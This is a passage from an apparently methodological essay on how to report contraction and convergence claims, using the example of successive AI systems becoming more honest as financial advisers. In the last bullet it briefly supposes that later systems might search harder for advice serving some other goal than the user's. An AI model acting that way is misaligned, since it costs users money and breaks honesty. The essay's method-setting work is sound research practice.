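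Some conclusions also hold under many distances. A linear process with an eigenvalue of 1 or more in absolute value is not a contraction under any norm, and the same sequences converge under all STARC distances for a given finite environment. Results like these are more informative than a contraction factor calculated under a single distance, because the converse theorems show that an analyst could have tailored that distance to the process.

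A comparison can sometimes avoid the problem of units. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares the sensitivity of two controller-design methods, one of which includes a safety requirement. The two bounds share the factors that carry units, so the paper can compare the pure numbers that remain. Sahoo and colleagues could have compared kinds of task in a similar way. On the estimates above, drift per unit of quality is about five times as high for truthfulness as for code, whether the quality scale ends at 1 or 100.

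### What a contraction claim should report

A standard result in reinforcement learning shows what a complete contraction claim includes. A value function estimates the long-run reward from each state, and a common algorithm repeatedly updates these estimates. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) specifies the space (bounded functions on the states), the distance (the largest difference in any state) and the contraction factor γ. It proves that the error after n updates is at most γⁿ times the initial error. The precision is justified because γ is the discount factor, which the researcher chooses and so knows exactly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly notes that the norm "has to be named" when stating such constants.

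Researchers who study AI values can't choose the contraction factor, so they have more to report. Suppose they want to claim that successive AI systems are becoming more honest as financial advisers. A sound report would include at least the following:

- **The distance, and why they chose it beforehand.** They might use the share of 500 financial decisions on which two systems give different advice. They should publish this choice before training begins and justify it by what the decisions cost users, not by how quickly the distance shrinks.
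- **The region it covers.** If the starting systems gave dishonest advice in 5% to 40% of cases, the claim applies to that range and to the kinds of decision in the test. The researchers should start several lineages from different points, including one that is already honest, and check that it stays honest.
- **The uncertainty in the factor.** An estimate of 0.82 might have a 95% interval of 0.70 to 0.97. After ten generations, that leaves anywhere from 3% to 74% of the initial distance. The researchers should also give a separate estimate of the chance that the process itself will change, as the climate panel did for its models.
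- **Results under rival distances.** These could include the worst case over a list of critical decisions, or a measure that gives costly mistakes more weight. Liu and Han's texts, for example, converged under one encoder and not under the other. If the distances disagree, the claim should be limited to those under which it holds.
- **The link to harm.** The researchers should show how much money users lose at different distances, and whether that relationship still holds when systems search harder for advice that serves some other goal. If later systems will manage the money themselves, the distance must also shrink fast enough to offset the larger losses they could cause.
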